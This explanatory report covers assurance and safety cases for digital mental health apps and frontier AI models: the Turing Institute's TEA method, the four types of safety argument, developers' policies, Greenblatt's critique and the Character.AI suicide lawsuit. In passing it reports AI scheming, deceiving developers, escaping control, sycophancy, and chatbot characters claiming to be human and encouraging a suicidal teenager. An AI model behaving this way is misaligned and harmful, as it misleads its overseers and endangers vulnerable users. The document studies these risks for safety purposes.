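Many students get mental health apps through their university, usually outside the NHS process. By 2021, more than half of British universities had a contract with SilverCloud or Togetherall, according to *Applying Trustworthy Assurance*, a study by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. SilverCloud sells online therapy courses, and Togetherall is an online peer-support community. Universities also recommend apps on their websites, and 15 of the 24 research universities in the Russell Group pointed students to the meditation app Headspace.

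*Trustworthy Assurance of Digital Mental Healthcare* (Burr and Powell, 2022) proposes that developers of digital mental health products write assurance cases for ethical goals, such as fairness or explainability. Buyers and users could then examine these cases. The Alan Turing Institute, where both researchers worked, later named the method *trustworthy and ethical assurance* (TEA).

Burr and Powell wanted developers to argue for clinical safety separately. They complained that existing checks left out other things that matter to users. The Digital Technology Assessment Criteria, the NHS form described in the previous section, covered clinical safety, data protection, security and compatibility with other systems. At the time, it had no questions about who gets a product's benefits and who bears its risks.

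A truthful accuracy figure can hide harm to a particular group. Burr, Arana and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare*, imagine a diagnostic tool that is right for 98 of 100 patients. If the other two are the only patients from a particular group, the tool is wrong every time for that group, yet its developer can truthfully advertise 98 per cent accuracy.

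### From project plan to argument

A TEA case has three layers. The *goal claim* at the top states the ethical goal. *Property claims* below it describe what the team did or how the product works to achieve that goal. *Evidential claims* at the bottom connect each property claim to a document or test result. Burr and Powell based this structure on GSN but left out some of its elements because they expected the full notation to put off people without an engineering background.

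A team finds the property claims by working through a model of the project's lifecycle. The model has three stages (design, development and deployment) and 12 activities, from planning the project to updating or withdrawing the product. At the start, the team asks which decisions in these activities will affect the goal and what evidence each will produce.

Burr and Powell give the example of a betting company that wants to explain to any customer why its software identified them as a problem gambler. During planning, the company holds workshops and learns that customers prefer plain-language explanations and trust them more if a professional auditor has checked them. These findings influence which algorithm the company later trains and what it documents for the auditor, so it already has most of the evidence when it writes its argument.

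For the goal claims, Burr and Powell suggest five principles, abbreviated to SAFE-D:

- *Sustainability*: the system keeps working safely and reliably, and its long-term effects are acceptable. Safety comes under this principle, as do security, robustness and accuracy.
- *Accountability*: outsiders can find out who was responsible for each decision, and auditors can check the records.
- *Fairness*: the system's risks and benefits fall equally on all affected groups, and it does not discriminate.
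- *Explainability*: people affected by the system can get an understandable account of how the team built it and why it produced a particular result.
- *Data quality, integrity, protection and privacy*: the data are good enough for their purpose, and the team handles them lawfully and keeps them private.

An *argument pattern* is a reusable template for an assurance case. It contains the claims that a particular goal usually needs, with blanks for the product, its users and its setting. Safety engineers already had such templates, and Burr and Powell drafted two more, for fairness and explainability, based on themes from their workshops. The explainability pattern covers how the team made its decisions and why the system gave a user a certain result. It also includes a claim that anyone can look up the project's funding and conflicts of interest, because users of mental health apps had raised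 the subject.

### The fairness pattern

The top claim of the fairness pattern is that using the product in its intended setting promotes fair outcomes and has equitable effects, in keeping with the goals of the people it affects. The table applies the four claims that support it to an invented chatbot, which a university offers to stressed students. The chatbot alerts a counsellor when a student seems to be at risk. The evidence is also invented, since Burr and Powell deliberately prescribed none. They thought the right evidence depends too much on the product and its users to set in advance, and that developers and regulators should work out standards for it.

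| Supporting claim | What the team must argue | Evidence the maker might offer |
|---|---|---|
| The team has identified, evaluated and mitigated the relevant biases | Each remedy is in proportion to the risk, and the team can explain why it left any bias alone | A list of biases, such as too few training conversations with non-native speakers of English, and the decision on each |
| The product does not unfairly exclude anyone | All students can use it, and they can still see a human counsellor | Tests with blind students; waiting times for counselling before and after launch |
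| The product does not worsen discrimination or create new forms of it | The team understands existing inequalities in mental health and has assessed the risk of adding to them; its data do not stigmatise anyone; the model works equally well for different groups; the chosen statistical measure of fairness suits the setting | The rate of missed alerts in each group, and the reasons for comparing that rate |
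| The product promotes sustainable and equitable mental health goals | It supports users' own decisions, avoids making them dependent in ways that limit their abilities, and improves outcomes for the most disadvantaged | A one-year follow-up of students' symptoms, friendships and use of the chatbot |

The team must also argue that it manages data openly and with informed consent, and that all affected groups find the product's purpose acceptable.

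The first three claims are mainly about avoiding unfair harm. Burr and Powell added the fourth because a product can treat all its users equally without helping any of them. The fourth claim also covers dependence, the hazard missing from the homework chatbot's log in the first section. A team that starts from this pattern has to think about dependence even if none of its engineers would have raised it. Patterns can have gaps too, and Burr and Powell warn against using them as checklists.

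A reviewer must also ask whether the evidence is relevant to the claim and sufficient to support it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Presenting Trustworthy Assurance* sets out one of Burr and Powell's examples, in which an organisation is considering a therapy chatbot for soldiers returning from deployment. The developer claims that the chatbot is an accessible alternative to a human therapist and offers soldiers' ratings of its on-screen character as evidence. The organisation could accept the ratings and still object that they show only that the character is friendly and realistic. In the first section's terms, this objection undercuts the claim without rebutting it.

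### What students and staff said

Between January and March 2022, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute interviewed administrators who led mental health teams at 10 British universities and held workshops with 25 students. They asked the administrators how they chose digital products, how they understood a university's duty of care, and what they thought of the assurance method. The students discussed which values mattered most to them and evaluated example products.

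Students complained that users did not know what companies did with their data and so could not consent to it. One pointed out that companies promise in their privacy policies to share data only with "trusted" organisations but never explain what makes those organisations trusted, and that nobody in a crisis will read the terms and conditions. Students wanted universities to tell them plainly about an app's limitations and how much privacy they would give up by using it.

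Students' distrust went beyond data. One student asked where the profit came from if the service was free to students. Another said that being offered an app makes students feel they are at the bottom of the list and not "ill enough" for support. Students saw some advantages, especially for people with anxiety or limited mobility, but worried that apps would dehumanise care and leave users more isolated.

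The administrators had doubts too, mostly about clinical evidence and low demand from students. One received at least three emails a week about new apps, and another described the offers as "a magic wand". Some purchases had little to do with students' needs. One administrator had wanted to replace Big White Wall (now Togetherall), but a manager insisted on renewing it. The manager thought it was worth £15,000 to be able to say the university offered the service to every student, whether or not it worked.

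Administrators liked the assurance method, and one called it "bloody brilliant". They hoped it would help them question suppliers whose presentations were slick but uninformative. But one wanted a very quick way to tell whether a product was worth considering, and an assurance case takes time and some technical skill to read. Administrators and students both worried that the cases were too complex for most students, who would be better served by a summary, with the full case available on request.

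The researchers also held two workshops, described in the Alan Turing Institute's *Co-Designing Trustworthy Assurance*, for policymakers, regulators, developers and other researchers. In the second, two groups tried to write assurance cases for a tool that advises psychiatrists during consultations, but neither finished. One group chose fair outcomes for patients as its goal, and the other chose support for the psychiatrist's professional judgement.

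Of the 15 participants who answered a survey afterwards, 13 agreed that the method would help identify ethical risks, and 12 agreed that it would help show others that a product is trustworthy. The rest were undecided on each question. Their written comments were more critical. One developer said that business deadlines leave little time for such work, and another said that open-ended cases would be hard to compare between manufacturers. A policymaker warned that many equality impact assessments, which organisations write to show how a decision affects different groups, are "little more than a tickbox exercise".

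The McPin Foundation, a mental health research charity, helped run separate workshops for people who had used digital mental health products. These participants were blunter about consent than the students. One said, "It is not consent because you are not informed." Another objected that users usually have to accept all of an app's terms or not use the app. Participants also feared that people would come to rely on chatbots and grow lonelier.

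The groups were small, and the researchers who ran the workshops were also promoting the method. Burr and Powell do not present the findings as generalisable. The workshops are useful evidence of what worries people about these products, but little evidence that assurance cases would address those worries, because no group completed one.

### Who decides that an app is fair?

The kettle maker in the first section had a limit of 15 serious scalds per million kettles. Fairness has no agreed figure like this, and people disagree even about what to measure. Burr and colleagues note that common statistical definitions of fairness often cannot all be satisfied at once.

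Suppose the university's chatbot serves 1,000 home students, 200 of whom need a counsellor, and 1,000 international students, 100 of whom do. In both groups, it raises an alert for 80 per cent of the students who need a counsellor and 10 per cent of those who do not.

| | Home students | International students |
|---|---|---|
| Students who need a counsellor | 200 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 80 |
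| False alerts | 80 | 90 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 67% | 47% |

The chatbot is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means that an alert should be equally reliable for everyone. Most alerts about international students are wrong, while two-thirds of those about home students are correct. The maker could make alerts equally reliable by cutting false alerts about international students from 90 to 40, but the false-alert rate would then be 4.4 per cent for international students and 10 per cent for home students. As long as the level of need differs between the groups and the chatbot raises some false alerts, no useful setting can satisfy both definitions.

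The fairness pattern requires the team to choose a measure and argue that it is the best one for the setting. In the account published by the Alan Turing Institute, claims are reasons that a developer offers to the people evaluating the case, and their validity depends partly on whether those people accept them as reasonable.

Burr and colleagues later developed this answer using *public reason*, an idea from moral and political philosophy. They argue that developers should give reasons that other people could accept in an impartial public discussion and, where possible, open their cases to criticism. This is also Burr and colleagues' reply to the charge of "ethics-washing", in which a company selects evidence to make a project look more ethical than it is. They expect outsiders to spot a weak argument more easily if they can see all of it. They compare the ideal to ALARP, a principle they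 say all reasonable people should accept, even if they disagree about what is reasonably practicable in a particular case.

The comparison with ALARP is partly right, because someone also had to judge that 15 scalds were tolerable. But once that limit is set, anyone can count the scalds and check whether the maker has exceeded it. ALARP also has the force of law, whereas no regulator has to approve a fairness case for a university's app, so in practice the buyer decides whether to accept it. A manager who would renew a service whether or not it worked would probably accept almost any argument that it was fair, and most students would see only a summary of the case.

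Taken literally, the requirement that all affected groups find the product's purpose acceptable gives every group a veto. One student in the workshops rejected the whole idea of automating mental health care.

The university and its students could make the claim easier to test by agreeing on a threshold before launch. For example, they could require that the rate of missed alerts differ by no more than five percentage points between home and international students. Choosing five would still be a judgement, but the results could then disprove the maker's claim.

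Even so, a year's data might not be enough to show whether the two rates differ. If 200 home students and 100 international students are in need, and a fifth of each group are missed, the margin of error on the difference between the rates is about ten percentage points. It would be larger for smaller groups. A team that worked with Burr and colleagues on a heart-imaging tool had a similar problem. Women made up 42 per cent of the tool's training data, but the team lacked the data to check its accuracy for many other groups.

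The method's developers acknowledge its practical difficulties. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies*, a case study on the British government's website, warns that writing a case may take significant time and involve many team members. Burr and Powell add that universities need staff who can review the cases, that small companies may struggle to produce them, and that developers currently have little incentive to write them. They suggest that universities use their joint purchasing power to demand assurance cases, and that developers share patterns to reduce the work. Burr and colleagues also concede that privacy and trade secrets may prevent a team from publishing its case. This is a serious problem because their answer to ethics-washing relies on outsiders seeing the argument.

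### From mental health to digital twins

The institute and the University of York turned the method into the TEA platform, a free, open-source website with training materials, a library of shared examples and a tool for building assurance cases. Representatives of the Care Quality Commission, NHS England, the data protection regulator and other bodies helped develop it, according to the University of York's *Advancing trust and ethics in AI-enabled and digital healthcare systems* (2024).

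Burr and colleagues demonstrated the platform on two medical products, neither of them for mental health. One predicts the risk of high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. The other is the heart-imaging tool, whose assurance case they describe as clearly incomplete. They also acknowledge that there are too few empirical studies of safety cases in healthcare, and even fewer of cases about ethical goals.

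The project then moved towards *digital twins*, computer models that mirror a particular physical system. The Alan Turing Institute's *About the Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* lists funding for work on digital twins from March 2024 and support from a programme on digital twins of the heart and circulation from October 2024. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies the method to a digital twin of British airspace. Other researchers have pursued the same general idea in *E-LENS* (2025), which proposes ethics assurance cases based on users' requirements.

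It is unclear how many people use the platform. Ecosyste.ms' *assuranceplatform*, an undated copy of the software's public statistics, lists 29 bookmarks and eight copies of the code. These numbers are small, but people can build a case on the website without looking at the code.

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a TEA case for a mental health chatbot built on a large language model, or an independent evaluation of the TEA platform. Burr and Powell published their patterns in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and parts of the fairness pattern would need reworking for such a product. A team can compare alert rates between groups, but a conversation has no single result to compare, so the team would first have to decide what counts as a bad reply and then have people rate conversations with students of different backgrounds. The claim about dependence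 would need little rewording, though the evidence for it would take months to collect.

Burr and Powell's plan for getting developers to write these cases also depends on universities being the developers' customers. A student who confides in a general-purpose chatbot on a personal account is using a product the university never bought, so the university has no contract through which to demand an assurance case.

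## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

When a student confides in a chatbot on a personal account, the company that makes the chatbot has to provide the safety argument. AI companies began taking up safety cases in 2024 to address other dangers. They and the researchers around them wanted to be able to argue that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models, would not help someone build a biological weapon or escape its developers' control.

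### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Two papers did the most to bring safety cases to AI, one published by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues in March 2024 and the other by Buhl and colleagues that October. Both groups cited the method's long use in dangerous industries as a reason to try it. Feakins and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities, draw on these papers to define a safety case. The British government's AI Security Institute added safety cases to its research agenda in 2024, and its researchers later wrote templates and partial examples.

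Clymer and colleagues proposed building a safety case from four kinds of argument:

- *Inability*: the model could not cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so.
- *Control*: the model might be able to cause the harm, but safeguards around it would prevent this.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause the harm, but it reliably behaves well.
- *Deference*: another AI system, which has earned credibility as an adviser, judges the model to be safe.

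*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes safety arguments as points on a scale of dangerous capability. If a model fails at every step of making a nerve agent, its developer needs only an inability argument. Once a later version can complete some steps, the developer has to argue that safeguards or the model's own behaviour will prevent the harm.

Clymer and colleagues focused on catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range of hazards, including a model's ability to help make weapons. In 2025, Habli and colleagues found that work on safety cases for these models dealt "almost exclusively" with large-scale risks. They saw major gaps in that work's treatment of more immediate harm from the products that companies build on the models.

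The four arguments would also work for smaller harms. If a chatbot never stores what a teenager says about self-harm, its maker can argue that it cannot bring the subject up a week later. But makers can rarely argue inability for psychological harm, because any model that can hold a conversation can write something cruel. They would have to rely mostly on control and trustworthiness arguments, which depend on evidence about how the model behaves with millions of different people.

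### What developers promise

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, manages catastrophic risk under a voluntary framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy. An October 2024 revision drew partly on safety cases. It required staff to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from certain dangerous capabilities, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that in this and other early versions of the policy, Anthropic also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

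Two weeks before it rewrote the policy in February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, according to its update history (Anthropic, 2026). Reaching the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to write an affirmative case about misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic conceded that the threshold was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like.

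The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July was still listed as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The term "safety case" appears only in its changelog. Anthropic recommends that all frontier developers make "a strong argument" that their models will not contribute to various catastrophes, but it does not commit to meeting every recommendation if its competitors do not. It promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers the threats it has considered, its evidence and safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk.

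Anthropic also stopped listing the specific controls future models would need, because it had found such lists too rigid. It now focuses on what a developer should be able to argue. British regulators moved from prescriptive rules to goal-setting for much the same reason.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) looks much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight numbered claims, some of which have sub-claims. For example, four sub-claims support the claim that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One of the four relies on experience with earlier models. This resembles the reliance on the Nimrod's flying record, but here past experience is only part of the support. Anthropic also argues, as its seventh claim, that it has considered the right threats, whereas the equivalent statement in the homework chatbot's safety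 case (A1) was only an assumption.

Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" approve each report, whereas a British nuclear operator has to satisfy a regulator with its safety case. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only in some circumstances, such as when the company withholds important information from the public version of a report on a highly capable model.

Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and addresses others through its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. An individual user's dependence on Claude would therefore fall outside the Risk Reports. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online commentary on the first of these reports, suggests adding a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which Anthropic would explain what it had left out and why, so that outsiders could challenge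 its reasons.

Google DeepMind has used safety cases more explicitly. According to Habli and colleagues, version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2025, included safety cases to show that DeepMind had sufficiently reduced the risk of a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. That version dealt almost entirely with misuse and models that deceive their developers.

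OpenAI has made a similar argument without calling it a safety case. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported that a training method cut a model's rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues read this as an implicit argument about risk reduction, in which the remaining scheming is residual risk. This argument also concerns deception by the model, and the result does not show whether the model is good for a lonely 15-year-old.

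### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases without using enough of the method. The main reason for using safety cases on AI is that dangerous industries already use them, but this reason applies only if the AI versions keep the techniques those industries rely on. If they do not, Feakins and colleagues suggest, researchers should use a different term for their work.

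Feakins and colleagues take their most specific example from a 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. The template uses Claims, Arguments, Evidence, a notation similar to GSN in which an argument should connect each claim to its evidence. Claim C2.2 is "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack". Feakins and colleagues object that no argument connects this claim to its evidence.

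Suppose the evidence is that the model failed 50 hacking exercises. The developer would still have to explain why the model could not help devise a new attack. If the exercises have known solutions, they may only measure whether the model can repeat old attacks. The testers may also have tried less hard than a criminal would. The missing argument would therefore have to include at least the claims that the exercises resemble new attacks and that the testers got the best performance they could from the model. Stating these claims would let a reviewer challenge the reasoning as well as check the test results. The homework chatbot had the same weakness when its maker used ten-message tests to support a claim about much longer conversations.

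The claim is also too strong, since safety engineers hardly ever argue that a risk is zero. But C2.2 is one step in one template, so it is more useful as an example of a common mistake than as evidence of how often researchers make it.

The objection about timing from the first section applies more widely. Clymer and colleagues focused on the decision to deploy a model, and Feakins and colleagues object that developers then call a model safe because they found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. A through-life case would include earlier decisions, such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data. It would also cover the organisation developing the model. Another paper by researchers at the AI Security Institute implies that arguments about a company's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think culture matters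 more as models become more capable.

They also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. A model that pursues the wrong goal is a recognised hazard, but Clymer and colleagues' definition of catastrophe leaves it unclear whether the fault counts before it has caused billions of dollars in damage. A safety engineer would count it from the start, as with the kettle's loose lid.

Feakins and colleagues' example of risk reduction shows how easily an analysis can overlook harm to users. In the example, a model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for developers to remove every dangerous passage. The developer then uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings teach the model which answers to give. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about written safety rules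 before it replies. Finally, the person responsible may accept that training on people's ratings has increased the risk of *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

In this example, the developer reduces the risk of a weapons attack but accepts a risk to its users from sycophancy, without estimating how much harm it could do. A full safety case would list sycophancy as a hazard with its own rating and safeguards. Feakins and colleagues also present a larger argument in GSN, but its top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Their main example leaves out psychological harm, even though they criticise other researchers for the same omission.

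Feakins and colleagues are less convincing when they criticize how AI researchers use the safety literature. For example, they object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that reviewers consider a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. They point out that the Ministry of Defence rejected Haddon-Cave's proposal to replace safety cases with risk cases. But he had mainly proposed a new name, so the ministry's decision is little evidence against having a second team argue that the system is dangerous.

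They also object to turning safety arguments into fixed standards, since a safety case should change with the product. Yet they recommend industry standards for particular hazards. Both positions can be reasonable if the standards set a minimum and the developer still has to argue that everything else is safe, as nuclear operators do with design codes.

### Why AI researchers might depart from the method

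Researchers have some good reasons for starting with the model and its capabilities. Instructions for a biological weapon are dangerous whichever app displays them. Habli and colleagues compare dangerous capabilities to a common-cause failure, in which a single fault affects many parts of a system at once. It makes sense to test the underlying model for these capabilities once, before thousands of companies build products on it.

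The comparison with aircraft engines also has limits. Engineers choose each part of an engine for a known purpose, but developers train a language model and then find out what it can do. Final tests therefore have to provide more of the evidence that a model is safe than they would for an engine. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that many quantitative methods from safety engineering will work on such uncertain systems, and they describe the AI researchers' tests as rigorous.

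These reasons are weaker when the concern is harm to users. The same low-calorie meal plan could help one person and worsen another's eating disorder, and the danger may depend on what the second person has been writing for the past month. Testing the model alone cannot show whether the plan is safe, because that depends on the user and the product.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt makes a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. He argues that asking researchers to write a safety case puts them in the position of defending a model, which distorts their judgement, and that pressure to make the company look good would distort it further. He also expects companies to continue even if they cannot make a good case, so writing one would bias their staff without stopping the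 companies.

He would rather have companies publish a risk report that collects the evidence for and against catastrophic risk. It would describe dangerous incidents, the company's failures to follow its own rules, interviews with employees, and questions where the evidence is too weak to rule out a danger. The report would not have to conclude how high the risk is. Independent experts would review it and comment publicly on whatever the company had removed.

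Greenblatt considers a serious objection to his proposal, namely that a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Scarce evidence then sounds like a reason to stop, because the company cannot show that its model is safe, rather than a reason to continue because nobody has found compelling evidence of danger. A company that only has to report evidence may also avoid looking for it. Greenblatt agrees that the burden should fall on developers, but he expects them to respond with bad safety cases and doubts that pointing out the flaws would lead to strong action. He would accept a safety case as one part of a risk report, where others could criticise it.

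Feakins and colleagues think Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", the failure that Haddon-Cave found in military aviation. In their view, a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what he wants. This answers part of the objection, but the bias that Hobbs described affects conscientious authors too. A commenter on Greenblatt's post doubted instead that renaming a document would much change what employees dare to write in it.

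Much of his objection depends on the lack of a regulator. An offshore operator that cannot make its case cannot legally run the platform, but an AI company that writes a safety case voluntarily can publish a weak one and release the model anyway. A report of the evidence from such a company is probably more useful than a safety case to outsiders, who can do their own reasoning but cannot obtain the company's records. Anthropic's Risk Reports now combine the two approaches. The company promises to investigate the case for risk, but in its August report it mostly argues that risks are low.

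### The BIG argument, layer by layer

Habli and colleagues propose a safety case structure meant to cover both catastrophes and everyday harm. Habli is one of the critics in the previous sections, so the proposal shows what at least one of them would accept. They call it the BIG argument because it is *balanced* (it weighs safety against values such as privacy), *integrated* (it connects ethical, social and technical claims) and *grounded* (it uses established safety practice). It is a set of GSN templates in three layers, each supporting the one above it.

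The top-level argument is ethical and follows a template called PRAISE. Its main claim is that the system distributes its benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable limits on people's autonomy equitably among everyone it affects. Separate arguments about doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy support this claim. The team must also show that no group bears the risks without any of the benefits, that the system does not entrench inequality, and that the team can justify its compromises between values. The template partly overlaps with the SAFE-D principles, but Burr and Powell left clinical safety to a separate argument, whereas this approach includes safety and ethics in one case.

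The middle layer covers the system in its setting and uses a template called SACE. The team argues that the product is sufficiently safe throughout its operating life, both within the conditions it was built for and outside them. To do this, the team identifies hazardous scenarios and turns each into safety requirements. It also has to justify its confidence in the list of scenarios.

Habli and colleagues illustrate this step with a satellite that detects wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95 per cent of the active fires in its images, locate each within 200 metres and raise the alarm within three hours of the fire starting. The other hazard is that firefighters go to a fire that does not exist, so the system may raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, which is the average for the existing alert service.

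The lowest layer covers the AI model. A team that trained the model for one purpose uses the AMLAS template, which has six stages: scoping, requirements, data, training, testing and deployment. For a general-purpose model, Habli and colleagues adapt Clymer and colleagues' four arguments and require the developer to define "unacceptable outcomes". The developer could include serious harm to a single user in that definition.

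Their best example of how the layers connect is a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to recommend doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat. The team defined a large change as more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses, and compared the model's recommendations with clinicians' decisions in the same cases.

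| | Large dose changes | Share of 2,160 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Modified model | 170 | 8% |

The original model recommended large changes more than 12 times as often as clinicians had made them. The team replaced one of its inputs, the time step, with the relative change in dose. It also added a penalty to the model's *loss function*, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

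new loss = old loss + *λ* × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0)

Here *V* is the change in dose from the previous step, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. A change of 0.5 adds no penalty, because 0.5 − 0.75 is negative and the formula replaces negative values with zero. A change of 1.25 adds 0.5*λ* to the loss. The model therefore learns to avoid large jumps unless their expected benefit outweighs the penalty. After retraining, it recommended large jumps in 8 per cent of cases.

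A reviewer can trace this argument from a danger to patients, to a limit on dose changes, to a particular term in the training formula. The example also includes a safety decision made during development, which Feakins and colleagues find missing from much of the work on frontier models. But it does not establish that the system is safe. The modified model still recommended large changes almost three times as often as clinicians made them, and the comparison does not measure whether patients would recover. The team would need an acceptance criterion to argue that 8 per cent is low enough.

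Psychological hazards are harder to treat this way. A dose is a number, so a team can measure a sudden change and penalise it, but a training program has no comparable measure of when a chatbot has become too important in a teenager's life. Developers could penalise a substitute, such as replies that discourage the user from seeing friends, but they would then have to argue that the substitute tracks the real harm.

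Habli and colleagues illustrate the layers with different products, including a dressing robot and the wildfire satellite, and call for case studies of complete arguments for real AI systems.

### Should the assistant remember a 15-year-old?

A hypothetical product decision shows how these approaches differ. Suppose a company wants its general assistant to remember its five million users aged 13 to 17 between conversations. Pupils would no longer have to explain their coursework every evening. Memory might also help the assistant notice that someone has mentioned skipping dinner in six separate conversations. But the assistant could mention something a user told it in private while the user's brother is on the same tablet, or come to seem like the only friend who really knows the user.

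A safety case about catastrophes would need only a paragraph to cover the decision to add memory. Remembering a pupil's coursework barely affects whether the model can help design a weapon, so the existing argument would still hold. Yet if memory caused serious psychological harm to one extra teenager in 100,000 each year, it would harm 50 teenagers annually, which is far below Clymer and colleagues' threshold for a catastrophe.

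Their types of argument would still be useful with a broader top claim. If the assistant stored nothing about health, sex or self-harm, the company could use an inability argument, because the assistant could not reveal such a disclosure to the brother. This argument would be only as reliable as the software that recognises these subjects, and the assistant would no longer notice the skipped dinners. If the company kept the memories, it would need a control argument, for example that a filter prevents the assistant from raising them unprompted.

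Following Feakins and colleagues, the company would begin before anyone built the feature. It would log the hazards, ask whether pupils could get most of the benefit if the feature remembered only schoolwork, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk. It would also state what evidence after launch would lead it to switch memory off.

Counting injuries after launch would probably not provide that evidence. If 5,000 of the five million teenagers would suffer serious psychological harm each year anyway, chance alone would typically move the total by about 70 in either direction (the square root of 5,000). An extra 50 cases would be too few to distinguish from that variation, even if the company learned of every case. The company would have to rely more on its design decisions and on how the assistant behaves in tests.

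Greenblatt's proposal concerns catastrophic risk, but the same approach would work here. The company would publish what it knows that counts against the feature, such as complaints from a trial, objections from its own staff, and questions it has not studied. Suppose teenagers in the trial spent 40 minutes longer with the assistant each day when memory was on. In a safety case, the company might present this as a sign that they found memory useful. In a risk report, it would also have to present the increase as possible evidence of dependence.

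The BIG argument would require the broadest answer.

| Layer | Question about memory | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical argument | Who benefits from memory, and who bears the risk? | Interviews with teenagers and parents; a record of how the company settled conflicts between privacy and safety |
| System in its setting | What happens on shared devices, or when a 12-year-old gets past the age check? | Tests on shared accounts; a way to turn memory off automatically when something goes wrong |
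| Model | Does the model handle distress worse when it has a long history with the user? | The same test conversations with and without a month of stored memories |

The ethical layer covers people the company might otherwise overlook. If a girl tells the assistant about a friend's pregnancy, the friend's secret enters its memory, though the friend may never have used the product. The friend bears a risk without any benefit, a combination PRAISE tells teams to eliminate. The company also has to decide whether parents may read the memories. Access could alert them to a crisis, but it could also stop a 16-year-old from confiding in the assistant or in other people. The company would have to justify its choice to parents and teenagers alike.

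For the other two layers, the company could borrow the wildfire team's idea of comparing the new system with the old one. It could require that the assistant direct distressed teenagers to human help at least as often with memory as without it, and test this before launch by running the same 400 conversations through both versions. Dependence is harder to test because it may take months to develop, and giving the assistant a simulated month of memories does not make a tester attached to it.

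All of this work depends on the list of hazardous scenarios in the middle layer. The brother with the tablet and the friend with the secret are easy to imagine, but the company needs a systematic way to find scenarios its staff haven't thought of.

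## Hazard analysis of a companion chatbot for teenagers

Companion chatbots are a hard test of engineers' systematic methods for finding hazards. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship over many sessions. Character.AI, one of the best known, is an app where people chat with AI characters, including fictional heroes, celebrities and therapists, or create their own.

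### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using Character.AI for about ten months. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology in August. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her allegations, which concern the app's design as well as what its characters wrote. She alleges that the characters stuttered, appeared to type their replies and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

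Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within a couple of months. He mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He spent more time alone in his room and quit his school basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. His parents then confiscated his phone, and he found it five days later. In his last messages he wrote about coming home to one of the characters, and the character encouraged him.

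Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the platform had no way to notify an adult when Sewell confided suicidal thoughts (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025). She also said the company had kept his final messages from her by calling them trade secrets.

No court has tested these allegations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted them as true only to decide whether the lawsuit could proceed. The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was protected speech and that the app was a service, not a product. Conway was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas expressed in it. She also ruled that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She dismissed the claim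 for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court then dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the defendants also settled four similar cases. Because the case settled before trial, no court decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death.

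Conway's distinction between design and content is useful for engineers too. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages and that users could not report problems or exclude indecent content. A company can fix all three without deciding in advance every sentence a character may write.

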